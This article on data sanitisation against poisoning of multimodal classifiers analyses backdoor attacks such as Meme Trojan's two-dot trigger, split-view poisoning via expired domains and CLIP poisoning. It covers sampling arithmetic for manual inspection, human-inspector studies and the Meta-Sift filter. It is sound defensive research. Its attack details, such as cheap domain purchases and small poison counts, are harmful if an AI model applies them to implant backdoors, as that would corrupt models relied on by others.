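# Cleaning possibly poisoned training data for multimodal classifiers: manual inspection and anomaly detection

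## How a multimodal training set is poisoned and what cleaning it means

Data sanitisation means finding suspect examples in a training set and removing them before training the final model. It defends against data poisoning, in which someone inserts or alters training examples to change what a model learns. A poisoned classifier can behave normally on almost all inputs but give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular mark. If the classifier takes both pictures and words, the mark can be in the picture, the words, or both.

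A developer who distrusts a dataset can have people inspect a sample of it or run an anomaly-detection algorithm, which scores every example by how much it differs from the rest. Both methods are used before the final model exists. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists training-data cleaning alongside two defences that start later, repairing trained models with clean data and screening suspicious inputs once a model is in use.

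### Classifiers that take in pictures and words

Hateful-meme detection shows why a classifier would need both the picture and the text. The task is to label each meme, a picture with a short text laid over it, as hateful or non-hateful. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) explains the task with the text "Love the way you smell today", which is a compliment on its own but an insult over a photograph of a skunk. Facebook's Hateful Memes Challenge of 2020 built this difficulty into its dataset with "benign confounders", harmless variants of hateful memes that differ from them only in the picture or only in the text. This complicates cleaning, because near-duplicates with opposite labels appear in unpoisoned sets of memes as well as in sets where an attacker has flipped some labels.

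Inside the classifier, picture and text first go separate ways. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the process as three steps. An encoder for each kind of input turns it into a list of numbers, a fusion step combines the lists into one joint representation, and an output layer turns that into an answer. For a picture *v* and a text *t*, the label *y* is

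*y* = *g*( *f*( *E*ᵥ(*v*), *E*ₜ(*t*) ) )

where *E*ᵥ and *E*ₜ are the encoders, *f* is the fusion and *g* the output layer. The list of numbers that represents a picture or a text is its embedding, and a well-trained encoder gives similar items embeddings that lie close together. Designs differ in where the fusion happens. In "late fusion" an image network and a text network each produce a score and the program averages the two. VisualBERT, a model from 2019, merges image and text features earlier and processes them jointly. The text itself can arrive by two routes: a person types it in, or text-recognition software reads it off the picture. Multimodal language models have since become common for this job, as *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) notes, and the three steps describe them as well.

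CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains on pictures with captions and needs no class labels. Researchers tested most filters on models of this kind. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) describe how training on a batch of *N* image-text pairs pushes the embeddings of the *N* true pairs together and those of the *N*² − *N* false pairings apart. They used batches of 128 pairs, which gives 16,256 false pairings per batch (own arithmetic). To classify a picture, the user writes a short prompt for every candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose prompt embedding is closest to the picture's. The similarity between the CLIP embeddings of an image and a text is called the CLIP score, and developers use it to measure how well a caption fits its picture.

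A meme classifier learns from a picture, a text and a label, while CLIP learns from only a picture and its caption. A mismatched caption in a CLIP training set therefore does the same harm as a wrong label in other training sets. A filter that catches mismatched captions may miss a meme whose text fits its picture but whose label is wrong.

### Poison, backdoors and triggers

A poisoned example is a training example that someone has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. The poison rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. Even a low rate can be enough to change the model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues added 125 pairs that joined sheep captions to aeroplane pictures, which made up 0.08% of one training set. When they then searched a set of unseen pictures using unseen sheep captions, an aeroplane appeared in the first five results 86.4% of the time, compared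 with 8.8% for their baseline.

The fault in those searches didn't depend on a special mark, so anyone looking for sheep could have noticed it. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a particular pattern in the image or the text. The target label is the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. A trigger in text is usually a text span, a short run of words or characters. The model learns a backdoor through ordinary training. If a pattern appears with one label often enough in the training data, the model learns to use that pattern to predict the label.

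In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives the poisoned examples wrong labels. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attack on text classifiers in which researchers inserted a trigger sentence into training texts and flipped their labels, with little effect on accuracy for clean inputs. In the equivalent attack on CLIP-type models, according to *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), the attacker adds a visual trigger to an image and replaces its caption with one that describes the target. Clean-label poisoning adds only the trigger and leaves the label or caption correct. This makes manual inspection much harder, because the inspector has no wrong label to notice when the trigger is invisible.

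### How poison gets in

Anyone who offers a labelled dataset for download controls every picture, text and label in it, and a developer who trains on it takes them all on trust. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) name third-party datasets as the usual source of the risk to hateful-meme detectors in *Meme Trojan*.

It was long unclear how an attacker could get altered examples into a dataset that someone else had scraped from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes one way. Many large image-text datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list. Some domain names expire in the meantime, and anyone who buys one can choose which images later users download from it, though the captions in the list stay the same. Carlini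 and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different things at the same address.

At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control over at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of 408 million image-caption pairs. That is about 41,000 images (own arithmetic). Older lists contain more lapsed domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so by its release in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets, returned no images, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

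They also tested whether an attacker who controlled only the images, and not the captions, could do damage. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained a CLIP-type model on the result. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the aim was to change the class of one chosen image, and more than 90% of the time when the aim was to make an image-safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe. Both attacks targeted single images chosen in advance and used no trigger, so the experiment is better evidence about how little poison a large model needs than about backdoors.

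Attackers can poison text in a similar way. Training sets often take Wikipedia text from periodic snapshots, which follow a predictable schedule. Moderators usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot made before the revert permanently keeps the malicious edit.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases of this attack by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC3M, an older set of about three million pairs, they found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found none, and as of 2023 they knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. Looking for changed pictures is a problematic way to clean data, because the ordinary decay of the web changes far more pictures than an attacker needs to. Between November 2021 and April 2022, about 175 million pictures in LAION-400M, some 43% of the collection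 (own arithmetic), changed enough for their CLIP embeddings to differ measurably from the originals, and nothing in the domains the team sampled looked malicious.

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match once a file has changed. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted integrity checks after the researchers' warning, but three large datasets released later had no hashes. A matching hash proves only that the user has the same file as the curator, so a file that was already poisoned when the curator collected it passes the check. Data sanitisation deals with poison in the files, regardless of who put it there or whether the hashes match. Neither hashes nor sanitisation helps against a backdoor that arrives inside a downloaded model, a route that Kapoor and colleagues also describe.

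### What the defender has, and how to score a filter

The defender has every picture, text and label in the training set. Public encoders such as CLIP can produce embeddings for all of it with modest compute. The defender can also train a provisional model on the suspect data, study how it behaves on each example, and then discard it.

The defender does not know the trigger, the target label or the poison rate, and in most cases does not even know whether the data is poisoned. Ordinary testing will not reveal this. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the malicious behaviour appears only when the trigger is in the input, so a poisoned model scores normally on a test set without the trigger.

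Filters therefore look for indirect signs. A poisoned example may be a local outlier, meaning that its surroundings in embedding space are sparser than those of its neighbours. It may have a low CLIP score because the attacker swapped the caption. It may share a text span with otherwise dissimilar examples. None of these signs is proof, since clean data also contains rare subjects, bad captions and stock phrases. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* describes existing defences for CLIP-type models, including data filters, as still not effective enough in practice. The paper aims to introduce a rival detector, which is a reason to read that assessment with some care.

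Two measures describe how well an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that receive the target label. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, which an attacker wants to keep high to avoid suspicion.

Poison recall is the share of poisoned examples that a filter removes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it removes. Many filters give each example a suspicion score and let the user choose the cut-off for removal. For these filters, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a random poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every poisoned example scores higher than every clean one.

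These numbers can be misleading when poison is rare. For example, if 85 of the 8,500 memes in a training set are poisoned, a filter with a poison recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% removes 68 poisoned memes and about 421 clean ones. Roughly six of every seven discarded memes were harmless, and 17 poisoned memes remain (own arithmetic). Poison recall doesn't show whether those 17 are enough to implant the backdoor, so one has to train a model on the filtered data and measure the attack success rate again.

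### Meme Trojan

The figures in that example come from a real attack, Meme Trojan, which Wang and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025. They describe it as the first backdoor attack on hateful-meme detection. Its trigger resembles two dots at the end of the meme's text. The dots are part of the image, but text-recognition software can also copy them into the text input, so one small change to the image can reach both encoders.

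Wang and colleagues chose this design because they assume an attacker who can alter some training data but not control the training, and who can later submit pictures to the detector but not type text into it. TrojVQA, an earlier attack on systems that answer questions about pictures, uses a visible image patch together with an added word such as "Consider". The attacker cannot enter that word in an automatic pipeline, and it looks odd to anyone who reads the text in the training set. Two dots look like the punctuation often found in ordinary memes, and the altered memes are very close to the originals on the paper's similarity measures.

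A further step blends learned image features into the dots so that the detector can distinguish them from real full stops. The dots' pixels can therefore differ from one meme to the next, although in the text they remain the same two characters.

The experiments used three public datasets. The Facebook set comes from the Hateful Memes Challenge, MAMI contains memes from Reddit and concerns misogyny, and HarMeme contains memes from Twitter about COVID-19 and the US election. Wang and colleagues added the trigger to a random 1% of the training memes and made "non-hateful" the target label. They then trained six detectors on each set and measured attack success both with typed text and with text that software had extracted from the picture. The table gives the attack success rates of the finished trigger. The numbers of poisoned memes are our own calculations from the 1% rate.

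| Dataset | Training memes | Poisoned memes | VisualBERT, typed text | VisualBERT, machine-read text | Six detectors, typed text | Six detectors, machine-read text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 8,500 | 85 | 1.000 | 0.867 | 0.933–1.000 | 0.833–0.967 |
| MAMI | 8,000 | 80 | 0.941 | 0.535 | 0.901–0.970 | 0.475–0.554 |
| HarMeme | 3,013 | 30 | 0.989 | 0.661 | 0.828–0.994 | 0.563–0.667 |

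The backdoor works nearly every time with typed text. It works less often with machine-read text, succeeding on most triggered memes in the Facebook set and about half of those in MAMI. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to text-recognition software that handles punctuation badly. Better software would presumably strengthen the attack, but it would also preserve the two dots more reliably in the extracted text, where a defender could look for them.

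The main results do not show how much the poison lowers accuracy, because they include no detector trained on clean data. They compare TrojVQA with two versions of the two-dot trigger, one with the blended image features and one without. The detectors were also weak. VisualBERT reached a clean accuracy of 0.656 on the Facebook set with typed text. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts 490 hateful memes in the challenge's test set of 1,000, so a program that always answered "non-hateful" would have an accuracy of 0.51 on it (own arithmetic). A detector this weak misses some hateful memes even without a trigger, and part of the attack success rate may come from those.

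Because the memes to be poisoned were drawn at random, many were already non-hateful, and the target label is correct for them. The paper does not discuss what this means for cleaning. Hateful memes make up 37.56% of the Facebook set. If the training part has the same share and every poisoned meme received the target label, about 32 of the 85 poisoned memes are mislabelled. On the same assumptions, only about 8 of 30 would be mislabelled in HarMeme, where 26.21% of memes are hateful (own arithmetic). The attack therefore mixes dirty-label and clean-label poisoning, and an inspector who checks only the labels would pass most of the poisoned memes in two of the three sets.

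Wang and colleagues tested one defence, Neural Polarizer, which adds a trainable component to the finished model to filter out traces of the trigger. On VisualBERT, attack success was still 1.000 on the Facebook set after the defence, and clean accuracy was 0.509, about chance. Attack success after the defence was 0.267 on MAMI and 0.575 on HarMeme. Because Neural Polarizer repairs the model after training, these results don't show whether anyone could have found the poisoned memes beforehand.

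Their supplement proposes, but does not test, cleansing the training set by either manually inspecting a subset or using anomaly detection to find outliers. It does not specify how large the subset should be, what the inspectors should look for, or which algorithm to use on which representation of the memes. It also proposes rewriting each incoming meme with generative models to remove any trigger, but that applies to the model in use and is not data sanitisation. Searches of preprints and the wider web up to October 2026 found no later test of manual inspection or anomaly detection against this attack. Any estimate of how well they would work against the two-dot trigger therefore has to rely on sampling arithmetic and experiments on other triggers.

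## How many examples must be inspected to find a poisoned one

Probability gives a minimum size for the subset of training data that Wang and colleagues proposed inspecting. Suppose a share *r* of the training set is poisoned and someone draws examples from it at random. Each draw misses the poison with probability 1 − *r*, so a sample of *n* examples contains no poison with probability

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

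For a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned example, *n* must be large enough to bring this down to 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*). When *r* is small, that is very nearly 3/*r*. At a poison rate of 1%, the rate in Meme Trojan, the answer is 299 examples, and at 0.01% it is 29,956. (All sample sizes and reading times from here on are own arithmetic.)

The formula assumes a dataset so large that taking one example out does not change the odds for the next. In a real set of 8,500 memes with 85 poisoned ones, the exact probability of drawing no poison is C(8415, *n*) / C(8500, *n*), the number of ways to pick *n* clean memes divided by the number of ways to pick any *n* memes. It drops below 0.05 at *n* = 293, six fewer than the simple formula gives. HarMeme is much smaller, with about 30 poisoned memes among 3,013, but still requires inspecting 285, so the size of the dataset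 hardly matters at a given poison rate.

The table assumes that an inspector spends 30 seconds on each item, looking at the picture, reading the text and checking the label. The last two columns cover harder versions of the task, explained below.

| Poison rate | Sample for one poisoned example | Reading time | Sample for two poisoned examples | Sample for one, if the inspector recognises 20% of them |
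|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 0.5 hours | 93 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours | 473 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours | 4,742 | 14,978 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 250 hours | 47,437 | 149,786 |

The bottom row is realistic for CLIP. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) poisoned 300 of three million image-caption pairs, or 0.01%, and the resulting backdoor worked on half of the test pictures that carried the trigger, a small patch. By 2025, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, described attack success at that poisoning rate as almost perfect. Reading all three million pairs would take 25,000 hours. Carlini and Terzis rule out full manual review because people train on uncurated data to keep it cheap, and review would remove that advantage. By contrast, one person could read all 8,500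 Facebook memes in about 71 hours, so the developer of a small classifier has less reason to sample.

### Recognising poison on sight

An inspector may see a poisoned example and fail to recognise it. If *s* is the chance that an inspector recognises a poisoned example when looking at it, then *r* × *s* replaces *r* in the formula, because only recognised poisoned examples count. At a 1% poison rate and *s* = 0.2, the sample rises from 299 to about 1,500, or 12.5 hours of reading. The value 0.2 is illustrative, since measured recognition rates depend on the trigger and on what the inspectors know.

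This calculation optimistically assumes that each look at a poisoned meme is an independent chance to spot it. An inspector who doesn't know that two dots can be a trigger, and who sees nothing else wrong with the meme, has an *s* of zero for every copy of it, so no sample is large enough. Or suppose that one inspector in five always spots the trigger and the other four never do. The average *s* is 0.2, but a single inspector picked at random has at most a 20% chance of success, however many memes they read. In that case, adding a second inspector would help more than having the first read another thousand memes.

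An inspector who checks only labels can find only the poisoned memes with wrong labels. If every poisoned meme in the Facebook set was labeled "non-hateful", about 38% of them have wrong labels. The sample then has to be just under 800 memes, even if the inspector judges every meme correctly.

Noticing a trigger is harder than noticing a wrong label, because a trigger may look odd only when it turns up again. The sample then needs at least two poisoned examples. The probability that it contains fewer than two is

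(1 − *r*)ⁿ + *n* *r* (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹

which falls below 0.05 at *n* = 473 for a 1% poison rate, or four hours of reading. For the two-dot trigger this is a bare minimum. Wang and colleagues found that almost 32% of memes sampled from their three datasets contain dots anyway. A sample of 473 would hold about five poisoned memes and some 150 others with ordinary full stops and ellipses, and the inspector would have to see that the five belong together.

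### Sampling within one label

In a typical backdoor attack, including a clean-label one, all the poisoned examples carry the target label. An inspector who can guess that label can therefore skip examples with other labels. The target label is easy to guess for a hateful-meme detector, because an attacker gains most from having hateful memes classified as "non-hateful". About 63% of the poisoned Facebook set would carry that label, so the poison rate among those examples is about 1.6%, and the inspector needs to check 187 examples instead of 299, which saves an hour.

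The saving grows with the number of labels, but only if the inspector has a reason to suspect one of them. In a dataset with 1,000 equally common labels and a poison rate of 0.01%, about 9% of the examples with the target label are poisoned, so inspecting 32 of them is enough. An inspector who doesn't know the target label has to read 32 examples of every label, or 32,000 in total, which is slightly more than random sampling of the whole dataset would require. CLIP's training data has no labels, but a developer worried about a sensitive subject can instead inspect the examples whose captions mention it.

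### When the dataset grows and the poison does not

If an attack needs a roughly fixed number *M* of poisoned examples in a dataset of *N*, the poison rate is *M*/*N* and the required sample is about 3*N*/*M*. The inspector must then read ten times as many examples when the dataset grows tenfold, even though the attacker needs no additional poisoned examples. Most of the evidence on how far *M* stays fixed as datasets grow comes from models other than multimodal classifiers.

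In the closest test, Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on datasets of different sizes with the same number of poisoned pairs. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong at 50,000 pairs and at three million. Over that range, the sample an inspector needs to find a poisoned pair rises from about 500 to about 30,000. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor stayed strong up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million, so the number of poisoned pairs needed depended somewhat on the dataset's size. To save computing time, they judged the backdoor's strength by how similar the models' embeddings of different patched pictures became instead of measuring attack success directly. Their trigger was in the picture, so the result may not apply to triggers in text.

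*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question, and it concerns language models. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the larger models read far more clean text. Some of the smaller models also trained on half or double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained every combination three times.

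The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the clean documents had the same average length as the poisoned ones, an inspector would need to sample about 86,000 documents for the smaller model and 1.9 million for the larger one.

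A meme classifier usually starts from an existing model and learns from a few thousand labelled examples, which resembles the study's smaller fine-tuning experiments more than its main ones. In one of these, Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a curve fitted to the results, the number needed grows as log log *N*, where *N* is the dataset size, which is almost flat. The researchers warn, though, that the curve's shape depends on the data and the mathematical operators allowed in the fit. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the model adjusts at each step, raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

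Souly and colleagues did not test multimodal classifiers. In its account of the study, Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for larger models or for behaviours more complex than producing gibberish. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must commit to their poisoned examples before defenders inspect the data. But a defender who relies on random samples loses much of this advantage as the dataset grows.

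Experiments on models that answer questions about pictures are less alarming. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three image-trigger attacks on LLaVA, an open model of this kind, failed completely at a poison rate of 0.1% but did implant the backdoor at 1%. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), some image triggers that worked poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%, where a sample of 59 would be enough to draw a poisoned example. The first experiment changed only the proportion of poisoned data, so a lower rate presumably also meant fewer poisoned examples. It doesn't show whether the same number of poisoned examples would have failed in a larger dataset.

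More clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the wrong label "7", together with correctly labelled examples of other digits. The classifier then read 9.8% of patched test digits from those other classes as sevens. This rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. They suggest that the contrast with clean digits teaches the classifier to associate the label "7" with the patch rather than with the kind of digit. In their language-model experiments, the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. The digit result also casts doubt on testing a group of suspect examples by training a model on them alone, because poison that looks harmless in that test can still implant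 a backdoor when mixed with clean data.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an inspector who would recognise any poisoned meme reads 299 random memes and finds none. Poison rates of 1% or more are then implausible, because at those rates a sample of this size would contain poison at least 95% of the time, but any lower rate remains plausible. In general, a clean sample of *n* memes puts an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the poison rate, or 3/(*n* *s*) when the inspector recognises only a share *s* of the poison. With *s* = 0.2, finding no poison in 299 memes rules out only rates above 5%. The Facebook set could then still contain some 425 poisoned memes, five times as many as Meme Trojan used.

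No sample can show that the rate is zero. If only one of the 8,500 memes is poisoned, an inspector would have to sample 8,075 of them for a 95% chance of drawing it. A few poisoned examples can be enough to change a model's answer for one particular picture. Carlini and Terzis succeeded in 40% of such attempts with three poisoned pairs among three million. An inspector would have to read 63% of that dataset, about 1.9 million pairs, for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the three.

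The probability that the dataset is clean also depends on how common poisoning is, so it isn't necessarily 95%. As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real case of poisoning in a web-scale dataset.

### From finding poison to removing it

A developer who only wants to know whether a downloaded dataset contains poison can stop at the first confirmed example and discard it all. At a 1% poison rate, a few hours of reading may be worth it for this purpose. A developer who wants to keep the data has to learn what the trigger is, which means inspecting at least the 473 memes calculated above and probably many more.

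Sampling removes almost none of the poison. A sample of 299 contains about three of the 85 poisoned memes, and discarding those leaves 82. Reading the entire dataset once with *s* = 0.2 would leave 68. Even if each reading gave an independent chance of noticing each poisoned meme, it would take 20 complete readings, or about 1,400 hours, to bring the average number remaining below one. Inspection can help remove the poison in a reasonable time if people identify the pattern and a computer then searches the whole dataset for it, or if people review only what a filter flags.

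A filter may not have to remove every poisoned example. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not, so a filter that caught 150 of the 250 would have been enough to stop that attack. An attacker who expects such a filter can insert more poisoned documents. Wang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the memes in every experiment, so their results don't show how many poisoned memes the two-dot trigger needs to work.

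## Studies of people inspecting poisoned data

The number of examples an inspector has to read depends on how often they recognise poison when they see it. In several experiments, mostly with pictures, this recognition rate ranged from nearly 100% for conspicuous triggers to little better than guessing for subtle ones.

### Altered traffic signs

WaNet, an attack from 2021, warps each poisoned picture slightly in the same way and adds nothing to it. To test whether people notice, Nguyen and Tran (2021) made altered copies of 25 randomly chosen pictures of traffic signs and mixed them with the originals. They did the same for four older triggers. Forty people learned how the attack worked and what its pictures looked like, then judged whether each picture was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per trigger.

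We calculated the last column of the table by applying the participants' error rates to a training set in which 1% of the pictures are poisoned.

| Trigger | Altered pictures caught | Genuine pictures wrongly flagged | Poisoned share of flagged pictures at a 1% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Blended-in pattern | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9% |
| Wavy stripes | 97.3% | 2.6% | 27% |
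| Fake reflection | 97.7% | 13.1% | 7% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 61.4% | 17.4% | 3% |

The participants caught more than 90% of the pictures with each older trigger, but only 61% of the warped ones. In a realistic training set, most of the pictures they flagged would be clean, even for the trigger that was easiest to spot.

The participants also had advantages that someone inspecting a downloaded dataset lacks. They knew which trigger to look for, half of the pictures contained it, and they could compare every altered picture with its original, which was in the same set. People who expect half of the pictures to be altered may also flag more pictures, so in a real inspection people could catch fewer altered pictures and raise fewer false alarms.

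### Pictures shown with their labels

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, ran a larger test that was closer to real inspection. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, to make one poisoned dataset for each of 16 attacks. Each dataset held 1,000 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The team recruited 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies and assigned three different inspectors to each dataset. The inspectors viewed pictures with their labels on a web page and judged whether each picture was clean and matched its label.

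The inspectors caught 91.67% of the poisoned pictures when the attack had changed only the label, and an average of 89.2% in ten dirty-label backdoor attacks. In five clean-label attacks, where the poisoned pictures have correct labels, they caught less than 14%. They also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures, so a poisoned picture with a correct label was only slightly more likely to be flagged than a clean one.

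The inspectors seem to have relied on the labels. Adding a trigger to a wrongly labelled picture did not make them more likely to catch it, although some of the triggers were visible patches. The ten dirty-label attacks included WaNet, whose warping is hard to see, so a picture with a subtle trigger can still have a label that is easy to question. Only three people inspected the label-only dataset, so the small difference between 91.67% and 89.2% means little. The gap between either figure and the 14% or less for clean-label attacks is too large to put down to the small number of inspectors.

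Poison was still far more common in this test than in a real attack. One picture in ten was poisoned, compared with one meme in a hundred in Meme Trojan and one pair in ten thousand in the CLIP attack by Carlini and Terzis. The inspectors also knew they were looking for poisoned pictures, which professional data labelers normally don't. Judging 1,000 small pictures is much less work than reading 8,500 memes, and neither study reports whether people missed more poison as they tired. Zeng and colleagues note that they used only one dataset, and that the effects of image resolution and subject matter remain to be studied.

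### Triggers in text

Text triggers range from obvious to nearly invisible. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes three that are commonly used in experiments. BadNet inserts rare words, and AddSent appends a fixed phrase. Hidden Killer, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses sentence structure as the trigger. A program rewrites each text into an uncommon structure while keeping its meaning. In one version, the sentence starts with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma, a subject and a verb phrase, as in "When the film ended, the audience left." An inspector looking for odd words would find none in such a sentence. They would have to compare many examples to notice that too many texts with the same label have this structure.

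*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) argues that annotators can easily filter out the ungrammatical or unusual texts that many older attacks produce. Its attack, AttrBkd, leaves the labels correct and uses subtle attributes of writing style as triggers, some of them extracted from the older attacks. In human evaluations, people often detected fewer of these texts than of the texts from the older attacks, while the new triggers often worked better. Attackers can therefore make triggers harder for inspectors to notice without making them less effective.

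Meme Trojan inserts two dots into the text, as BadNet inserts rare words, but the dots are far less conspicuous. None of these experiments showed people pictures and texts together, so they don't provide a recognition rate for this trigger.

### Wrong labels as a clue

An inspector may notice that a hateful meme is labelled harmless without noticing the trigger. If inspectors did as well on memes as Zeng and colleagues' inspectors did on animals and vehicles, one inspector who read the entire Facebook set would catch about 29 of the roughly 32 mislabelled memes among the 85 poisoned ones. That inspector would also flag about 768 of the 8,415 clean memes (these estimates are own arithmetic).

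This estimate is probably optimistic, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is hateful, while almost everyone agrees on whether a picture shows a frog. The benign confounders in the Facebook set make wrong labels even harder to spot.

Having several people read each meme would reduce the false alarms. If three people read every meme and the majority decided, they would catch 98% of the wrong labels, flag about 200 clean memes, and take 213 hours (own arithmetic). This assumes that the readers make mistakes independently, which they wouldn't, because some memes are hard for everyone.

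Even an inspector who judged every label correctly could not separate poison from ordinary labelling mistakes. If, for illustration, the original annotators had mislabelled 3% of the clean memes, the inspector would find about 250 innocent mistakes along with the 32 poisoned memes, so a wrong label is weak evidence of an attack. The poisoned memes are all hateful memes labelled "non-hateful", but many of the innocent mistakes might be too.

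How the inspector handles a wrong label could matter more than whether they suspect an attack. Deleting all 32 mislabelled memes would leave 53 with the two-dot trigger, all labelled "non-hateful", so the trigger would still predict that label perfectly among the poisoned memes. Correcting the 32 labels would leave the trigger on 32 hateful and 53 non-hateful memes, about the same proportions as in the rest of the set. The trigger would then be almost useless for predicting the label, and a classifier would gain little from learning it (own arithmetic and reasoning).

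In principle, careful relabelling could disable this attack without anyone noticing the dots, though the studies did not test this. People would have to check the whole dataset, and the correct labels they changed by mistake would lower the classifier's accuracy. Relabelling would also do nothing against purely clean-label poisoning.

### What a few missed poisons do to a reference set

People can check a small part of the dataset carefully and let an algorithm compare the rest with it. Many defences need a reference set of clean examples, and their developers usually assume one is available. Zeng and colleagues tested how five of these defences perform when the reference set contains some poisoned examples.

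| Defence | Purpose | Poison in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find poisoned pictures | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.11% found |
| MNTD | Tell poisoned models from clean ones | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor from a model | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% attack success |
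| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor from a model | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% attack success |
| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

Only the frequency detector cleans training data before the final training, and it was by far the most fragile. One poisoned picture among 100 references made it nearly useless. The other defences got worse more gradually. With 30 poisoned references, Neural Cleanse still kept attack success below the 97.4% measured without any defence.

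People are unlikely to produce a clean enough set when the poisoned pictures are correctly labelled. At a 1% poison rate, 100 randomly chosen pictures have a 37% chance of all being clean. If inspectors with the error rates measured by Zeng and colleagues first reject everything that looks suspicious, the chance rises to 89% for dirty-label backdoors but only to 39% for clean-label attacks (own arithmetic).

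Existing algorithms did not reliably do better than people. Zeng and colleagues used five scoring methods to select the 1,000 least suspicious pictures from poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. No method avoided poisoned pictures in every attack, and several did worse than random selection on some attacks. In one case, all 100 pictures a method selected from the target class were poisoned.

Their own algorithm, Meta-Sift, assumes that a model trained on clean examples will make large errors on poisoned ones. It works as follows:

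1. A model trains on the whole dataset for one pass, treating all examples equally.
2. In a second pass, a small additional network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, based on the size of the model's error on it. The network adjusts these weights so that a model trained mainly on the high-weight examples does as badly as possible on the low-weight ones.
3. The program repeats this with different random seeds, producing several pairs of models and weighting networks.
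4. Each pair scores randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the pictures. The program averages the weights and selects the examples with the highest ones in each class.

Meta-Sift used five such pairs to select 1,000 pictures in about 500 seconds, and none of them were poisoned in any of the 12 attacks tested on CIFAR-10. It also selected clean sets from traffic signs, faces and parts of ImageNet, a large picture collection. The frequency detector caught 88.5% of the patch-poisoned pictures when Meta-Sift chose its references, compared with 89.3% when its references were known to be clean.

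Meta-Sift failed when half of the examples were poisoned, which is unlikely in practice. More importantly, it could reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, too little to train a good classifier. It therefore supplies reference examples for other defences rather than replacing them.

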